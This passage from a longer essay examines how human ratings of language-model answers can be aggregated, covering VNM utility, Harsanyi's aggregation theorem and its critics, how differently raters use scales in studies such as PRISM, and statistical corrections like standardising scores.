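The error is smaller when each model's texts vary widely in worth, because rounding then adds about half a point on average to both models' scores. It is also smaller when raters round at different places, and it is largest when one model's texts cluster just below a threshold that most raters share.

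Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, usually from 0 to 100, which make rounding almost harmless. But a finer scale doesn't ensure that equal gaps in score reflect equally strong preferences. Karim may keep scores above 90 for answers that delight him, so a five-point gap there would reflect a much stronger preference than a five-point gap near the middle.

### From strength of preference to choices between gambles

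Ruth's choices between gambles gave her VNM utilities of 1 for a full answer, 0.7 for a short one and 0 for a wrong one. If we ask her to score the three answers by how much she likes them, she might honestly give 100, 50 and 0. She likes the short answer halfway between the other two, but its VNM utility is above 0.5 because she dislikes risking a wrong answer.

| | Ruth's average score | Ruth's expected VNM utility |
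|---|---|---|
| Always the short answer | 50 | 0.7 |
| 60% full, 40% wrong | 60 | 0.6 |

A developer who trains for the highest average score will choose the second model, although Ruth would choose the first. Her scores accurately measure the strength of her preferences, but the developer mistakenly averages them as if they described her choices under risk.

Decision theorists have long distinguished VNM utility from utility in riskless situations. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes Leonard Savage's 1954 warning against confusing VNM utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Peter Wakker later observed that applying VNM utilities to welfare, or to any choice without risk, is open to dispute. A normal rating task involves no risk, since the rater compares finished answers. The developer could ask about gambles instead. But behavioural economists have found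 that people's choices between gambles often break the VNM conditions, so the replies might not fit any VNM utility.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example in which the fourth VNM condition fails for text generators. Suppose a company prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y, and neither ever writes anything offensive. If the same small share of offensive text is then mixed into the output of both, the fourth condition implies that the company should still prefer X. But if any offensive text makes a chatbot unusable, the company will switch off both and no longer care which is better. X's texts still have a higher average utility, so average utility no longer matches the company's preference.

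The company may still be acting rationally. The VNM conditions concern gambles in which only one outcome happens, but a chatbot in use produces thousands of texts, all of which actually occur, and a few of them can destroy the value of the rest. The average utility of the possible answers is a reasonable measure of the model for one person asking one question, but it may be the wrong measure for a company deciding whether to release the model, even if the score for each answer is accurate.

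A five-point scale also can't show how much worse a harmful answer is than a useless one, because neither can score below 1. Suppose 99% of one model's answers deserve a 4 and 1% are dangerous. If raters give the dangerous answers a 1, the model averages 3.97 and ranks above a harmless model that averages 3.9. If they could give those answers −100, the first model would average 2.96.

### An experiment with stories

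People also differ in how they judge a whole system from single texts. One person may prefer the system that wins most comparisons, while another may prefer the system whose worst text is less bad. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose asking raters about the systems directly. A rater reads several texts from each system and estimates, from 0 to 100%, the chance that one writes better than the other. The researchers average these estimates and test whether the average differs from 50%.

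They tried this in 2022 on four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. From smallest to largest, the versions were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The researchers hired 100 raters online and kept 90, excluding those who weren't native English speakers or who took part more than once. Each rater read 25 stories, written by the four models and by people in response to the same five prompts, without knowing which writers were human. Each rater then gave five percentages comparing the writers, and scored the first story by each writer from 1 to 5.

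The researchers expected raters to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, and human stories to ada's. Because of an earlier study, they expected no preference between human stories and davinci's.

| Comparison | Expected | Average estimated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and ada | Babbage better | 68.8% | 0.644 |
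| Curie and babbage | Curie better | 63.0% | 0.322 |
| Davinci and curie | Davinci better | 57.5% | 0.244 |
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0% | −0.822 |
| Human and davinci | No difference | 54.4% | −0.389 |

The percentages matched all five expectations at a 10% significance level, corrected for multiple comparisons. The average scores matched only two, that babbage and the human writers would each score higher than ada. In the average scores, curie's lead over babbage and davinci's lead over curie weren't significant, but davinci's lead over the human writers was.

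Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the scores misrepresented what raters preferred, but their experiment supports this only weakly. The average scores put the four models in the expected order, and each score covered one story, while each percentage was based on five stories from each writer. The researchers argue that lack of precision doesn't explain the failures, because their tests were very unlikely to miss differences of the size they observed. But if that were true of curie's and davinci's leads, the tests would have found them significant. The surprising result for human stories may also reflect what raters preferred. The researchers had cut the longer human stories so that none exceeded the longest machine-written story for the same prompt, and raters may have disliked stories that stopped early.

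Raters were 68.8% confident that babbage beat ada but only 58% confident that human writers beat ada, although they rated human writers about level with davinci, which should be well ahead of babbage. The researchers acknowledge that these percentages measure confidence, not strength of preference. Ruth, for example, may be 95% sure that one writer is very slightly better. Her percentage can help to rank two systems, but it can't replace her utility in Harsanyi's sum.

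### Whether VNM utility measures good

Even if every score were a VNM utility in a common unit, Amartya Sen's objection to Harsanyi would still apply. Sen denied that Harsanyi had justified utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total amount of good that people get. VNM utilities come from choices between gambles, so they may reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how good the outcomes are for them.

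Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a VNM utility equal to the square root of a person's good. Someone with this utility prefers 4 units of good for certain, with a utility of 2, to an even chance of 9 or nothing, with an expected utility of 1.5. The person is cautious enough to turn down the gamble even though it offers 4.5 units on average. If Ruth and Karim are both like this, adding their utilities can rank options differently from adding their good.

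| | Ruth's good | Karim's good | Total good | Sum of VNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Only Ruth gains | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

A utilitarian would let only Ruth gain, but a planner who adds VNM utilities would let both people gain, because a unit of good adds more utility for someone who has little. That planner is a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs a further premise. They think the theorem is still important because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, so that being cautious about one's own good goes with giving priority to the worse off.

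Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" to add up. They also quote the economist John Weymark, who extended the critique in 1991. VNM theory starts from a ranking of gambles, which we usually represent by expected utility because it is convenient. But we could square every utility and adjust the planner's formula to match. The planner would make the same choices, though the formula would no longer be a plain sum. Weymark concluded that "the use of such representations is arbitrary". Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that this technical objection is separate from the ethical objections to utilitarianism, so even a convinced utilitarian could accept it.

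Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose policies by the sum of VNM utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare, which Harsanyi called a "camouflage operation". He had a point about policy, because if we accept the premises of his theorem, we must rank policies by a weighted sum of VNM utilities, whatever they measure. Suppose a planner adds up units of good instead, and must choose between giving Ruth and Karim 4 units each and tossing a coin to decide whether both get 9 or both get nothing. The toss has the higher expected total, 9 units against 8, so the planner chooses it even though both people would rather have the 4 units, which violates strong Pareto.

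The critique matters to a developer mainly because it bears on what the scores measure. If Ruth and Karim score answers by the amount of good they get from them, and their VNM utilities are the square roots of those amounts, a developer who accepts Harsanyi's premises should add the square roots of their scores. Adding the scores themselves would maximize total good, but the developer would need an argument other than Harsanyi's theorem for doing so.

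The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, doubts that "amount of good" had a definite meaning that VNM utility could fail to match. She compares it to "mass". Newton's followers held both that mass doesn't depend on speed and that momentum is mass times velocity. According to special relativity, no single quantity satisfies both claims. Rest mass satisfies the first and relativistic mass the second, so the old word didn't clearly refer to either, and later physicists had to choose a meaning. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory, as "twice the size" was for the boxes in the warehouse. If so, Harsanyi could choose the VNM scale without contradicting anything earlier utilitarians had clearly meant.

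Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale, including counting steps in happiness, much as Edgeworth did, or measuring whatever in the brain produces happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. But nothing guarantees that equal steps on such a scale would matter equally. VNM utilities at least come from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so they have some connection to how much a change matters. Greaves presents her conclusion about the word's meaning as tentative. If she is right, Sen's demand for proof that VNM utility equals well-being has no definite content. But her argument only permits Harsanyi's definition and doesn't require it, so a prioritarian could adopt a different one. She also accepts that Harsanyi's result is only a weighted sum, so her reply doesn't support equal weights.

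Fleurbaey and Mongin instead accept Sen's demand. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's good, independent of gambles, and ranks risk-free outcomes by the total. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while satisfying the VNM conditions and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of VNM utilities must then rank risk-free outcomes the same way as the sum of people's good. With square roots, no weights make the two sums agree about every outcome. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's good can vary continuously and independently enough, the sums agree only when each person's VNM utility is that person's good with a different zero and unit. Any planner who meets Harsanyi's premises must then rank policies by a weighted sum of people's good.

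The proof shows that a utilitarian can't both accept Harsanyi's premises about gambles and hold that VNM utility mismeasures good, but it doesn't show which to give up. Someone who thinks people are cautious about their own good can deny that the utilitarian ranking extends to gambles in the required way, and the coin toss for 9 units or nothing is a counterexample. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that critics may reject the VNM or Pareto conditions, as Diamond did. They also leave open whether the weights are equal. Greaves objects that they assume from the start a definite measure of good, which she doubts exists.

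Ng (1999) argues that VNM utility and the utility needed for judging welfare are the same. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he finds their proposal inadequate as a normative defence of Harsanyi. The missing premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis, is that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it offers at least as much expected good. Under this hypothesis, 4 units of good for certain would be worse for Ruth than an even chance of 9 or nothing, which many people would find hard to believe.

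### What a rater is reporting

Harsanyi's theorem combines the utilities of the people whose interests count. Raters often judge answers to other people's questions, so a score may not measure the rater's own utility. Suppose Ruth gives 80 and Karim gives 60 to an answer to a stranger's question about a headache.

| What the scores report | What the average of 70 stands for | Whether Harsanyi's theorem applies |
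|---|---|---|
| How much Ruth and Karim each like the answer | The average of two people's preferences | Yes, if the scores are VNM utilities in a common unit |
| How much the answer helps the stranger | An estimate of one person's benefit | Only when the developer adds this benefit to other users' benefits |
| How well the answer follows written guidelines | An estimate of how the developer would judge it | No |

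The theorem most directly concerns personal satisfaction. But Ruth and Karim don't have the headache, and how much they enjoy reading the advice hardly matters in itself. Their satisfaction is useful if they are users or their tastes represent users' tastes.

If Ruth and Karim are estimating the stranger's benefit, the sum should contain one term for the stranger, and averaging their scores is one way to estimate it. Adding every rater's score would wrongly give more weight to people whose advice had more raters. If five raters judged the advice to this stranger and three judged the advice to someone else, the stranger would count five thirds as much as the other person. The estimates also need to reflect what the stranger would choose under risk, which Ruth and Karim may not know.

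Scores for following guidelines estimate the developer's ranking, not the rater's utility. The developer is the planner in Harsanyi's theorem. The planner's ranking results from adding people's utilities, so estimates of that ranking can't also be the utilities in the sum. If the developer weighed users' interests when writing the guidelines, the theorem applies to that earlier decision.

Developers have given raters very different roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", a line Coyne (2026) quotes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in another 2022 paper, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and didn't select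 them for agreement. Coyne reads OpenAI's raters as extending the researchers' judgement and Anthropic's as supplying independent evidence.

Raters could also have authority to decide how a model should behave. Coyne compares a randomly chosen, representative group of raters to a "mini-legislature" and suggests majority rule as a starting point for combining their decisions. Raters who are asked whether a model should be able to produce a certain joke, for example, are voting on policy. Adding their replies as if they were personal utilities can count some interests twice. If Ruth enjoys the joke but marks it down because it would upset Karim, his dislike lowers both her score and his own.

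OpenAI's instructions also told raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater can't tell from this whether to apply the company's policy, their own standard or the community's. Ruth may then report what she likes while Karim guesses what the company wants, and the average of their scores would have no clear meaning even if they used a common unit. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing suitable raters for each. For the headache answer, doctors could check the dose and a representative group of users could say how much they like the tone. Harsanyi's theorem would be relevant to combining the users' replies, but not the doctors'.

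## How differently people use the same rating scale

Raters who agree about an answer can still score it differently, because their offsets or unit factors differ. Offsets matter when different people score different answers, and unit factors bias a large sample only if they are correlated with raters' preferences. A developer therefore needs to know how much offsets and unit factors vary, and whether people with large unit factors tend to have different preferences from everyone else.

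### Questions with the same answer for everyone

If Ruth rates her happiness at 80 and Karim rates his at 65, she may be happier or she may just give higher numbers. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) separated these explanations by adding calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed answers from the 3,358 who passed their quality checks. Each person used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer 33 questions about their own well-being and 18 calibration questions. For nine of the calibration questions, people rated pictures, such as how dark a circle was or how curvy a line was. For the other nine, they read about a situation, such as having a good or bad memory, and rated it as if it were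 their own.

Everyone sees the same circle, so if Ruth gives it 80 and Karim gives it 65, the gap comes from scale use or random error. One circle can't show whether their offsets or their unit factors differ, but several circles of different darkness can. The researchers average everybody's scores for each question, plot one person's scores against those averages, and fit a straight line. They call the slope of the line the person's stretcher. It is the unit factor relative to the average person's, which is 1. They call the height of the line the shifter, which is the offset. They measure it near 60 on the scale, because at zero a person with a steep line would seem to have a low offset. In their model,

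score = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (average score − 60) + error

Suppose Ruth has a shifter of 8 and a stretcher of 1.3, while Karim has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 0.7. Without errors, they would score three circles like this:

| Average person's score | Ruth | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 46 |
| 60 | 68 | 60 |
| 80 | 94 | 74 |

Ruth's scores rise by 52 points from the lightest circle to the darkest, and Karim's rise by 28. Although her shifter is higher, she gives the lightest circle a lower score than he does.

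When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one demographic group's average scores against another's, straight lines fit the data well, with correlations between 0.95 and 1.00. The plots would still be straight if everyone squeezed their scores for the dark circles together near the top of the scale in the same way, so the fit doesn't show that equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in darkness.

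### How much offsets vary

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that shifters have a standard deviation of 7.9 points. If shifters follow a bell curve, about a third of people score the same thing at least 8 points higher or lower than average. Random error is larger, with a standard deviation of about 18 points for a single answer near the middle of the scale, so the shifter accounts for about a sixth of the variation between people's scores for one circle. Averaging a person's scores over many questions reduces this error but not the shifter. But only 55% of the variance in shifters lasted when 2,472 of the participants answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later.

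Raters who label data for AI differ in similar ways. In *SHOE* (2026), a paper on a measure for computer vision, raters scored the similarity of interactions between people and objects from 0 to 4. They all used the same criteria, but one gave 0 more often than the others, another gave 4 most often, and two kept mostly to the middle. The first two seem to differ in offset, and the last two may have smaller unit factors.

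*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains scores that 1,500 people gave to chatbot answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers from different models, and placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't tie each score to earlier ones. The researchers gave no guidelines on what counts as a good answer. Because everyone scored different answers, someone with a high average may have received better ones, so we can't infer a person's offset from that average.

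New raters can help by scoring the same answers. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared such ratings with the original ones in PRISM. People who read the answers gave scores that were on average 0.4 points higher than the original users' scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who listened to the answers scored them 7.3 points higher, and language models rating the written answers scored them 10.3 points higher. So two groups of people can have nearly equal averages even if individuals within them differ, but changing the format can move a whole group's average by about as much as a typical individual's shifter. The scores can't rule out that the listeners really did enjoy the answers more.

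The strongest evidence that offsets are small comes from research funding. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed the 89,284 that met its conditions. Reviewers scored grant applications from 1 to 7. On average, a reviewer's score was 0.57 points away from the average score that similar reviewers gave the same application.

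| Source | Share of the variation in distance |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between reviewers | 3.1% |
| Differences between applications | 24.1% |
| Differences between funders | 17.0% |
| Differences between funding programmes | 0.5% |
| Unexplained | 55.2% |

The 3.1% is a share of the variation in disagreement, not in the scores, and it probably understates the offsets. Distance ignores whether a score is too high or too low, so a moderate offset has little effect on it. For example, if a reviewer's random errors follow a bell curve and the reviewer is also harsh by half the standard deviation of those errors, their average distance from the correct score is only about 12% greater than that of an unbiased reviewer with the same spread of random errors.

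In a more informative calculation, Hesselberg and colleagues normalized the scores within each reviewer to remove leniency and strictness, and average disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. If the distribution of scores kept its shape, variance fell by about 3%, compared with the sixth that shifters explain among the online workers. The method isn't perfect, because reviewers saw different applications and some may have received better ones. Still, offsets seem to be a minor source of disagreement among these reviewers.

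The difference between the two studies is plausible, because most of the grant reviewers worked from shared written criteria and each contributed, on average, more than twenty reviews to the analysis, while the online workers had a slider labelled only at its ends. A developer with detailed guidelines and experienced raters may therefore see smaller offsets than one who collects scores as PRISM did.

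Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications. They use a classification by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which separates a judge's general harshness from harshness towards certain kinds of case and from day-to-day changes. The unexplained 55.2% can include the last two. If one reviewer cares most about originality and another about practical benefit, their disagreement will appear there, along with any careless mistakes. Reviewers can therefore value very different things even if their general harshness is similar.

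### How much units vary

Raters with small offsets can also have very different units. For example, two reviewers may agree about three applications while one of them uses more of the scale.

| Application | Narrow scorer | Wide scorer | Average | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Strong | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Both reviewers average 5, so neither is harsher, and on each application they are equally far from the average of their two scores. An analysis like Hesselberg and colleagues' would find no stable difference between them and would attribute all the variation in disagreement to the applications. Yet the wide scorer uses two points to mark a difference that the narrow scorer marks with one. The 3.1% therefore doesn't limit how much reviewers' units can differ. The 1.5% would be more relevant if the normalization also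 equalized reviewers' spreads, but Hesselberg and colleagues describe it only as removing leniency and strictness.

The calibration questions do measure units, at least for judgements of the same thing. Benjamin and colleagues assume that stretchers follow a bell curve and estimate a standard deviation of 0.29, so 95% of people have a stretcher between about 0.4 and 1.6. On those figures, one person's stretcher is more than twice the other's in about one in eight randomly chosen pairs. It is more than three times the other's, which was the ratio between the wide and narrow scorers in the earlier 60–40 example, in about 3% of pairs. Stretchers are also more stable than shifters, with 88% of the variance in stretchers persisting over the seven weeks.

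Estimates for individuals are much less certain. Even with 18 calibration questions, a person's estimated stretcher has a typical standard error of 0.27, almost as large as the true variation between people. Benjamin and colleagues designed their corrections for groups because corrections for individuals would be too noisy. Two researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, evaluated the study in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), and both praised it highly. Prati's main concern was that most surveys have room for only two or three calibration questions, and he was unsure how well the method would work with so few. Benjamin and colleagues said they would consider this in their revision.

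A person's stretcher for circles may also differ from their stretcher for other subjects. In a larger follow-up, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. Habits that carried over across topics accounted for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. The rest depended on the topic, so calibrating raters with circles would miss some of the differences in how they score chatbots.

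Benjamin and colleagues checked their method by asking people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and later to give it in feet and inches. If the ratings followed actual height perfectly, the standardized slope between the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before correction and 0.85 afterwards, and for weight it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Correcting scale use explains only part of this improvement, because the method also removes estimated random error, which raises a standardized slope by itself. In the well-being questions, error accounted for about four fifths of the variance that the full correction removed.

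Using circles to calibrate feelings requires a larger assumption. If Ruth feels everything twice as strongly as Karim, but each fits the scale to their own best and worst answers, they could still score every circle identically, and the calibration questions would not detect the difference. Kaiser raised a related difficulty in his evaluation. People are more likely to see a circle in the same way than to imagine the same life, but they are more likely to rate an imagined life the way they rate their own than to rate a circle that way. He was unsure whether any one question could meet both requirements.

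Each person's average score for the pictures had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average score for their own well-being. For the described situations, the correlation was 0.39. Perhaps people rate described situations much as they rate their own lives, but they may also have filled in missing details from their own experience. In that case, the situations would no longer have the same true answer for everyone.

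Benjamin and colleagues recognize that a common scale isn't enough for adding welfare. Economists would also have to assume that people interpret the question as intended, and that the right measure of utility is the common scale itself rather than some stretched version of it. A calibrated score would show a developer how the average person would have reported Ruth's judgement, but not how much weight to give to her getting the better answer.

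### Whether the steps are even

A single unit factor describes a rater only if a step near the bottom of the scale stands for as much as a step near the top. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this for Likert scales, which offer a fixed set of ordered options, with 1,268 people in the United Kingdom. They used four methods:

- They asked half the participants to treat the steps of a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 as equal, and compared the two halves' answers.
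- They asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with height in feet and inches.
- They did the same for weight.
- They explained uneven scales to people and asked them to show, with a set of sliders, how far apart they took the options to be.

Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven the gaps between neighbouring options were by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if the gaps are equal and 1 if the whole distance lies between two neighbouring options. They found 0.105 with the instruction to use equal steps, 0.111 for height, 0.151 for weight and 0.105 with the sliders, and concluded that people depart only mildly from even spacing.

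Even these small numbers reflect large differences between gaps. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten gaps with an average size of 1, and their largest possible standard deviation is 3. A result of 0.105 therefore means a standard deviation of about 0.32 (0.105 × 3). If half the gaps were short and half were long, the short ones would be 0.68 and the long ones 1.32, almost twice as large. For weight, the long gaps would be more than two and a half times as large as the short ones.

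The four methods also gave conflicting results about which gaps between options were wide. The comparison with the instructed group suggested that the options from 0 to 4 covered more satisfaction than the higher ones, while the height ratings suggested wide gaps near the top. A developer couldn't use these results to correct a scale, because it isn't clear which gaps to widen.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how uneven steps would affect published research. They repeated analyses from 72 economics papers on well-being and looked for the mildest uneven spacing that would reverse the sign of each of 3,163 results. About 20% changed sign under some spacing no more uneven than their experiments made plausible. Comparisons of size were much less reliable. For example, the estimated trade-off between income and unemployment could change tenfold. Adding scores requires comparing sizes, since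 the developer has to know how large Ruth's gain is relative to Karim's loss.

Their mathematical framework assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way, so it doesn't address differences between raters, but the sliders give some evidence about them. About 42% of people said their steps were equal, 11% chose one kind of curve, 9% chose the opposite kind, and 30% drew a pattern of their own. The people with equal steps counted as zeros in the average of 0.105, so the others must have averaged about 0.18. If people can describe their own habits accurately, a point near the top of the scale is worth more than a point near the bottom to some raters, and less to others.

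### What the spread of PRISM scores can show

A developer can't easily find a rater's unit factor from the spread of their scores, because the spread also depends on the strength of the rater's preferences and on the answers being rated. In PRISM, people compared answers from different models in the first round of a conversation, and two answers from the same model in later rounds. Their scores were closer together in the later rounds, and Kirk and colleagues note that those answers were also more alike in style and content.

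Some of the spread is also noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person rated an identical answer to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. A large difference between two scores therefore need not reflect any difference in preference. The researchers searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves.

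Kirk and colleagues chose a numerical scale because it lets people express how strongly they prefer an answer, and because scores can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that it "carries less interpersonal comparability than ordinal preferences". When they ranked the 21 models, they avoided most of the problem by counting how often each model's answer beat another's in the same person's scores, which removes offsets. Units still mattered slightly because the ranking used a 5-point threshold for ties. If Ruth scores two answers 70 and 62, and Karim, whose unit factor is half hers, scores them 65 and 61, her 8-point gap counts as a win and his 4-point gap as a tie.

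The study used two measures of how well a model serves a population. One is the model's average score, which treats everyone's points as equal. The other is the chance that a person gives the model their highest score in the first round, which doesn't depend on the size of anyone's points. By the second measure, even the best model for the American sample had only a 45% chance of winning against three others chosen at random. Using both measures is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make one person's points comparable with another's.

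### Whether scale use goes with preferences

Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use is related to several characteristics that might also be related to taste. The estimates in this table hold people's other characteristics constant.

| Characteristic | Difference in shifter | Difference in stretcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Married and not separated | +1.24 | −0.06 |
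| Unemployed, compared with working full-time | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| One step up a six-level scale of religious attendance | +0.66 | −0.04 |

The stretcher is about 0.2 lower for people who attend religious services more than once a week than for people who never attend. In PRISM, both religious and non-religious people asked the models "Does God exist?" Suppose the same gap holds when people score chatbots, with frequent attenders having an average stretcher of 0.9 and non-attenders 1.1. If equal numbers of each had equally strong but opposite preferences between two answers, there would be 11 points against the attenders' answer for every 9 in its favour.

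However, all the demographic characteristics together explain only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% in stretchers. Most of the variation is between people of similar age, income and religion, so choosing a demographically balanced group of raters wouldn't remove it.

How much correcting for scale use changes conclusions about well-being depends on the survey question. Each step up in religious attendance was associated with 1.8 points less anxiety before correction, but only 0.9 points less after it. For life satisfaction, the figure fell only from 1.9 points to 1.6. In his evaluation, Kaiser considered the small changes for life satisfaction the most important result, and good news for research on well-being. But he wanted to see the result repeated in other countries and in traditional surveys, because almost all the evidence came from American online workers.

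Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the covariance between people's stretchers and their well-being, the quantity that biases an average score. For life satisfaction it was −0.86 points, which implies a correlation of about −0.18. People with large stretchers were slightly less satisfied, so the raw average of 65.9 was about one point too low. When the same people score two things, the biases partly cancel. The estimated covariances for the four main well-being questions ranged from −0.57 to −0.86, so a comparison of any two of their averages would be wrong by at most 0.3 points. A second estimation method gave a wider range, from 0 to about −1, but even that would allow an error of only about one point in 100.

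We can use these figures to work out when differences in unit could change which of two answers wins. The unit factors have a standard deviation of 0.29 around an average of 1. Even if they correlated perfectly with preferences, they could change the winner only if the average difference in utility between the answers were less than 0.29 of its standard deviation across people. If those differences follow a bell curve, the contest would have to be closer than about 61% to 39%. With a correlation of 0.18, it would have to be closer than about 52% to 48%. I find this fairly reassuring about large samples. But 0.18 is a correlation with life satisfaction, and the correlation with a preference for long answers, or for one side of a political argument, could be quite different.

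Research on AI safety has compared how groups of raters use a scale, but not their units. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, examines two sets of ratings. In one, people of different ages, genders and ethnicities scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and trained experts marked the same images as safe or unsafe. In the other, people scored 107,620 online comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. The study avoids a model with one offset and one unit factor per rater, because earlier research had found that people's rating habits are often more complicated.

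They instead measure how well a group's scores match a reference, which is either the experts' verdicts or the scores of everyone outside the group. The first measure tests whether, with each higher score, an item is more likely to be unsafe according to the reference. Suppose experts reject 20% of the images that a group scores 1, 40% of those it scores 2, and 38% of those it scores 3. A score of 3 doesn't indicate greater harm than a 2, so the measure falls. The second measure tests whether the group generally gives unsafe items higher scores than safe ones.

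| Ratings and reference | Main result |
|---|---|
| Images, compared with experts | Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest results on the first measure but were similar to other groups on the second |
| Images, compared with other raters | Black groups had the lowest results on both measures |
| Comments, compared with other raters | Groups for whom religion was important, and LGBTQ+ groups, had lower results on the first measure; people aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results |

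Black raters weren't the lowest when Mishra and colleagues used the experts' verdicts as the reference, which shows how much the results depend on that choice. They suggest that the majority may not recognize some harms that a historically marginalized group does, while the experts' guidelines may cover those harms. They warn against using the measures to exclude groups and recommend examining the items on which a group differs.

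The first measure also depends on where a group puts the cutoff between safe and unsafe scores, not only on how well it recognizes harm. Suppose two groups both use all five scores. The first gives every unsafe image at least a 2 and every safe one a 0 or 1, and it gets the maximum of 1. The second gives every unsafe image at least a 1 and every safe one a 0. It separates the images just as well but gets only 4/6, or about 0.67. A low result can therefore mean that a group uses the numbers differently, that it sees different harms, or both. Two groups could also get identical results even if a one-point step meant twice as much harm in one group as in the other, because the measures don't compare the size of steps between groups.

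Of the three things a developer needs to know, ratings measure offsets best, as long as people judge the same fact. Offsets varied substantially among online workers using an unmarked slider and very little among grant reviewers. The calibration questions show that units vary too, but only for judgements that have the same correct answer for everyone. Ratings don't show how much preference a point from each rater represents, or whether people with large unit factors favour different chatbot answers than other people do. To estimate even part of the link between unit factors and favoured answers, a developer would need the same people to answer calibration questions and score the same chatbot answers.

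## Statistical corrections for raters' scales

Most statistical corrections start from a linear model such as *s* = *a* + *b*·*u*, then subtract an estimate of the rater's offset *a*, divide by an estimate of the unit factor *b*, or both. Scores alone can't separate *b* from the strength of a rater's preferences, so each correction has to assume that something is equal for all raters. Asking for amounts of money instead of scores requires the same kind of assumption.

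| Correction | Corrected score | Data needed | Treated as equal for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | (*s* − rater's mean) ÷ rater's standard deviation | Several scores from each rater | Average and spread of utility over the answers each rater scored |
| Offset model | *s* − estimated offset | Raters who share some answers | Unit |
| Reference answers | (*s* − score for worst) ÷ (score for best − score for worst) | Each rater's scores for two references | Utility of each reference |
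| Calibration questions | 60 + (*s* − 60 − shifter) ÷ stretcher | Each rater's scores for things such as circles | True answer to each calibration question |
| Willingness to pay | Amount offered for the better answer | An amount for each pair of answers | Value of a dollar |

### Standardising each rater's scores

If a rater's scores follow the linear model, standardising them cancels both *a* and *b* and leaves the rater's utility, measured from that rater's own average in multiples of that rater's own spread. *QoNext* (2025) standardised 15,768 ratings that over 70 people gave to AI answers to remove "individual scaling bias", then converted the results back to a scale from 1 to 5 and averaged them.

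Suppose Ruth scores answer A at 100 and answer B at 0, while Karim scores them at 49 and 51. Both raters average 50, but Ruth's standard deviation is 50 and Karim's is 1.

| | Ruth | Karim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| B, raw score | 0 | 51 | 51 |
| A, standardised | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B, standardised | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A has by far the higher raw sum, but the standardised scores tie. If Karim hardly cares which answer he gets, the raw sums are right, and standardising has made his faint preference count fifty times as much relative to Ruth's. But if he never strays more than a point from the middle of the scale, scores of 49 and 51 may express his strongest preference, in which case the tie is right. Benjamin and colleagues criticise standardising in general for mixing up differences in how people use the scale with real differences in what they are reporting.

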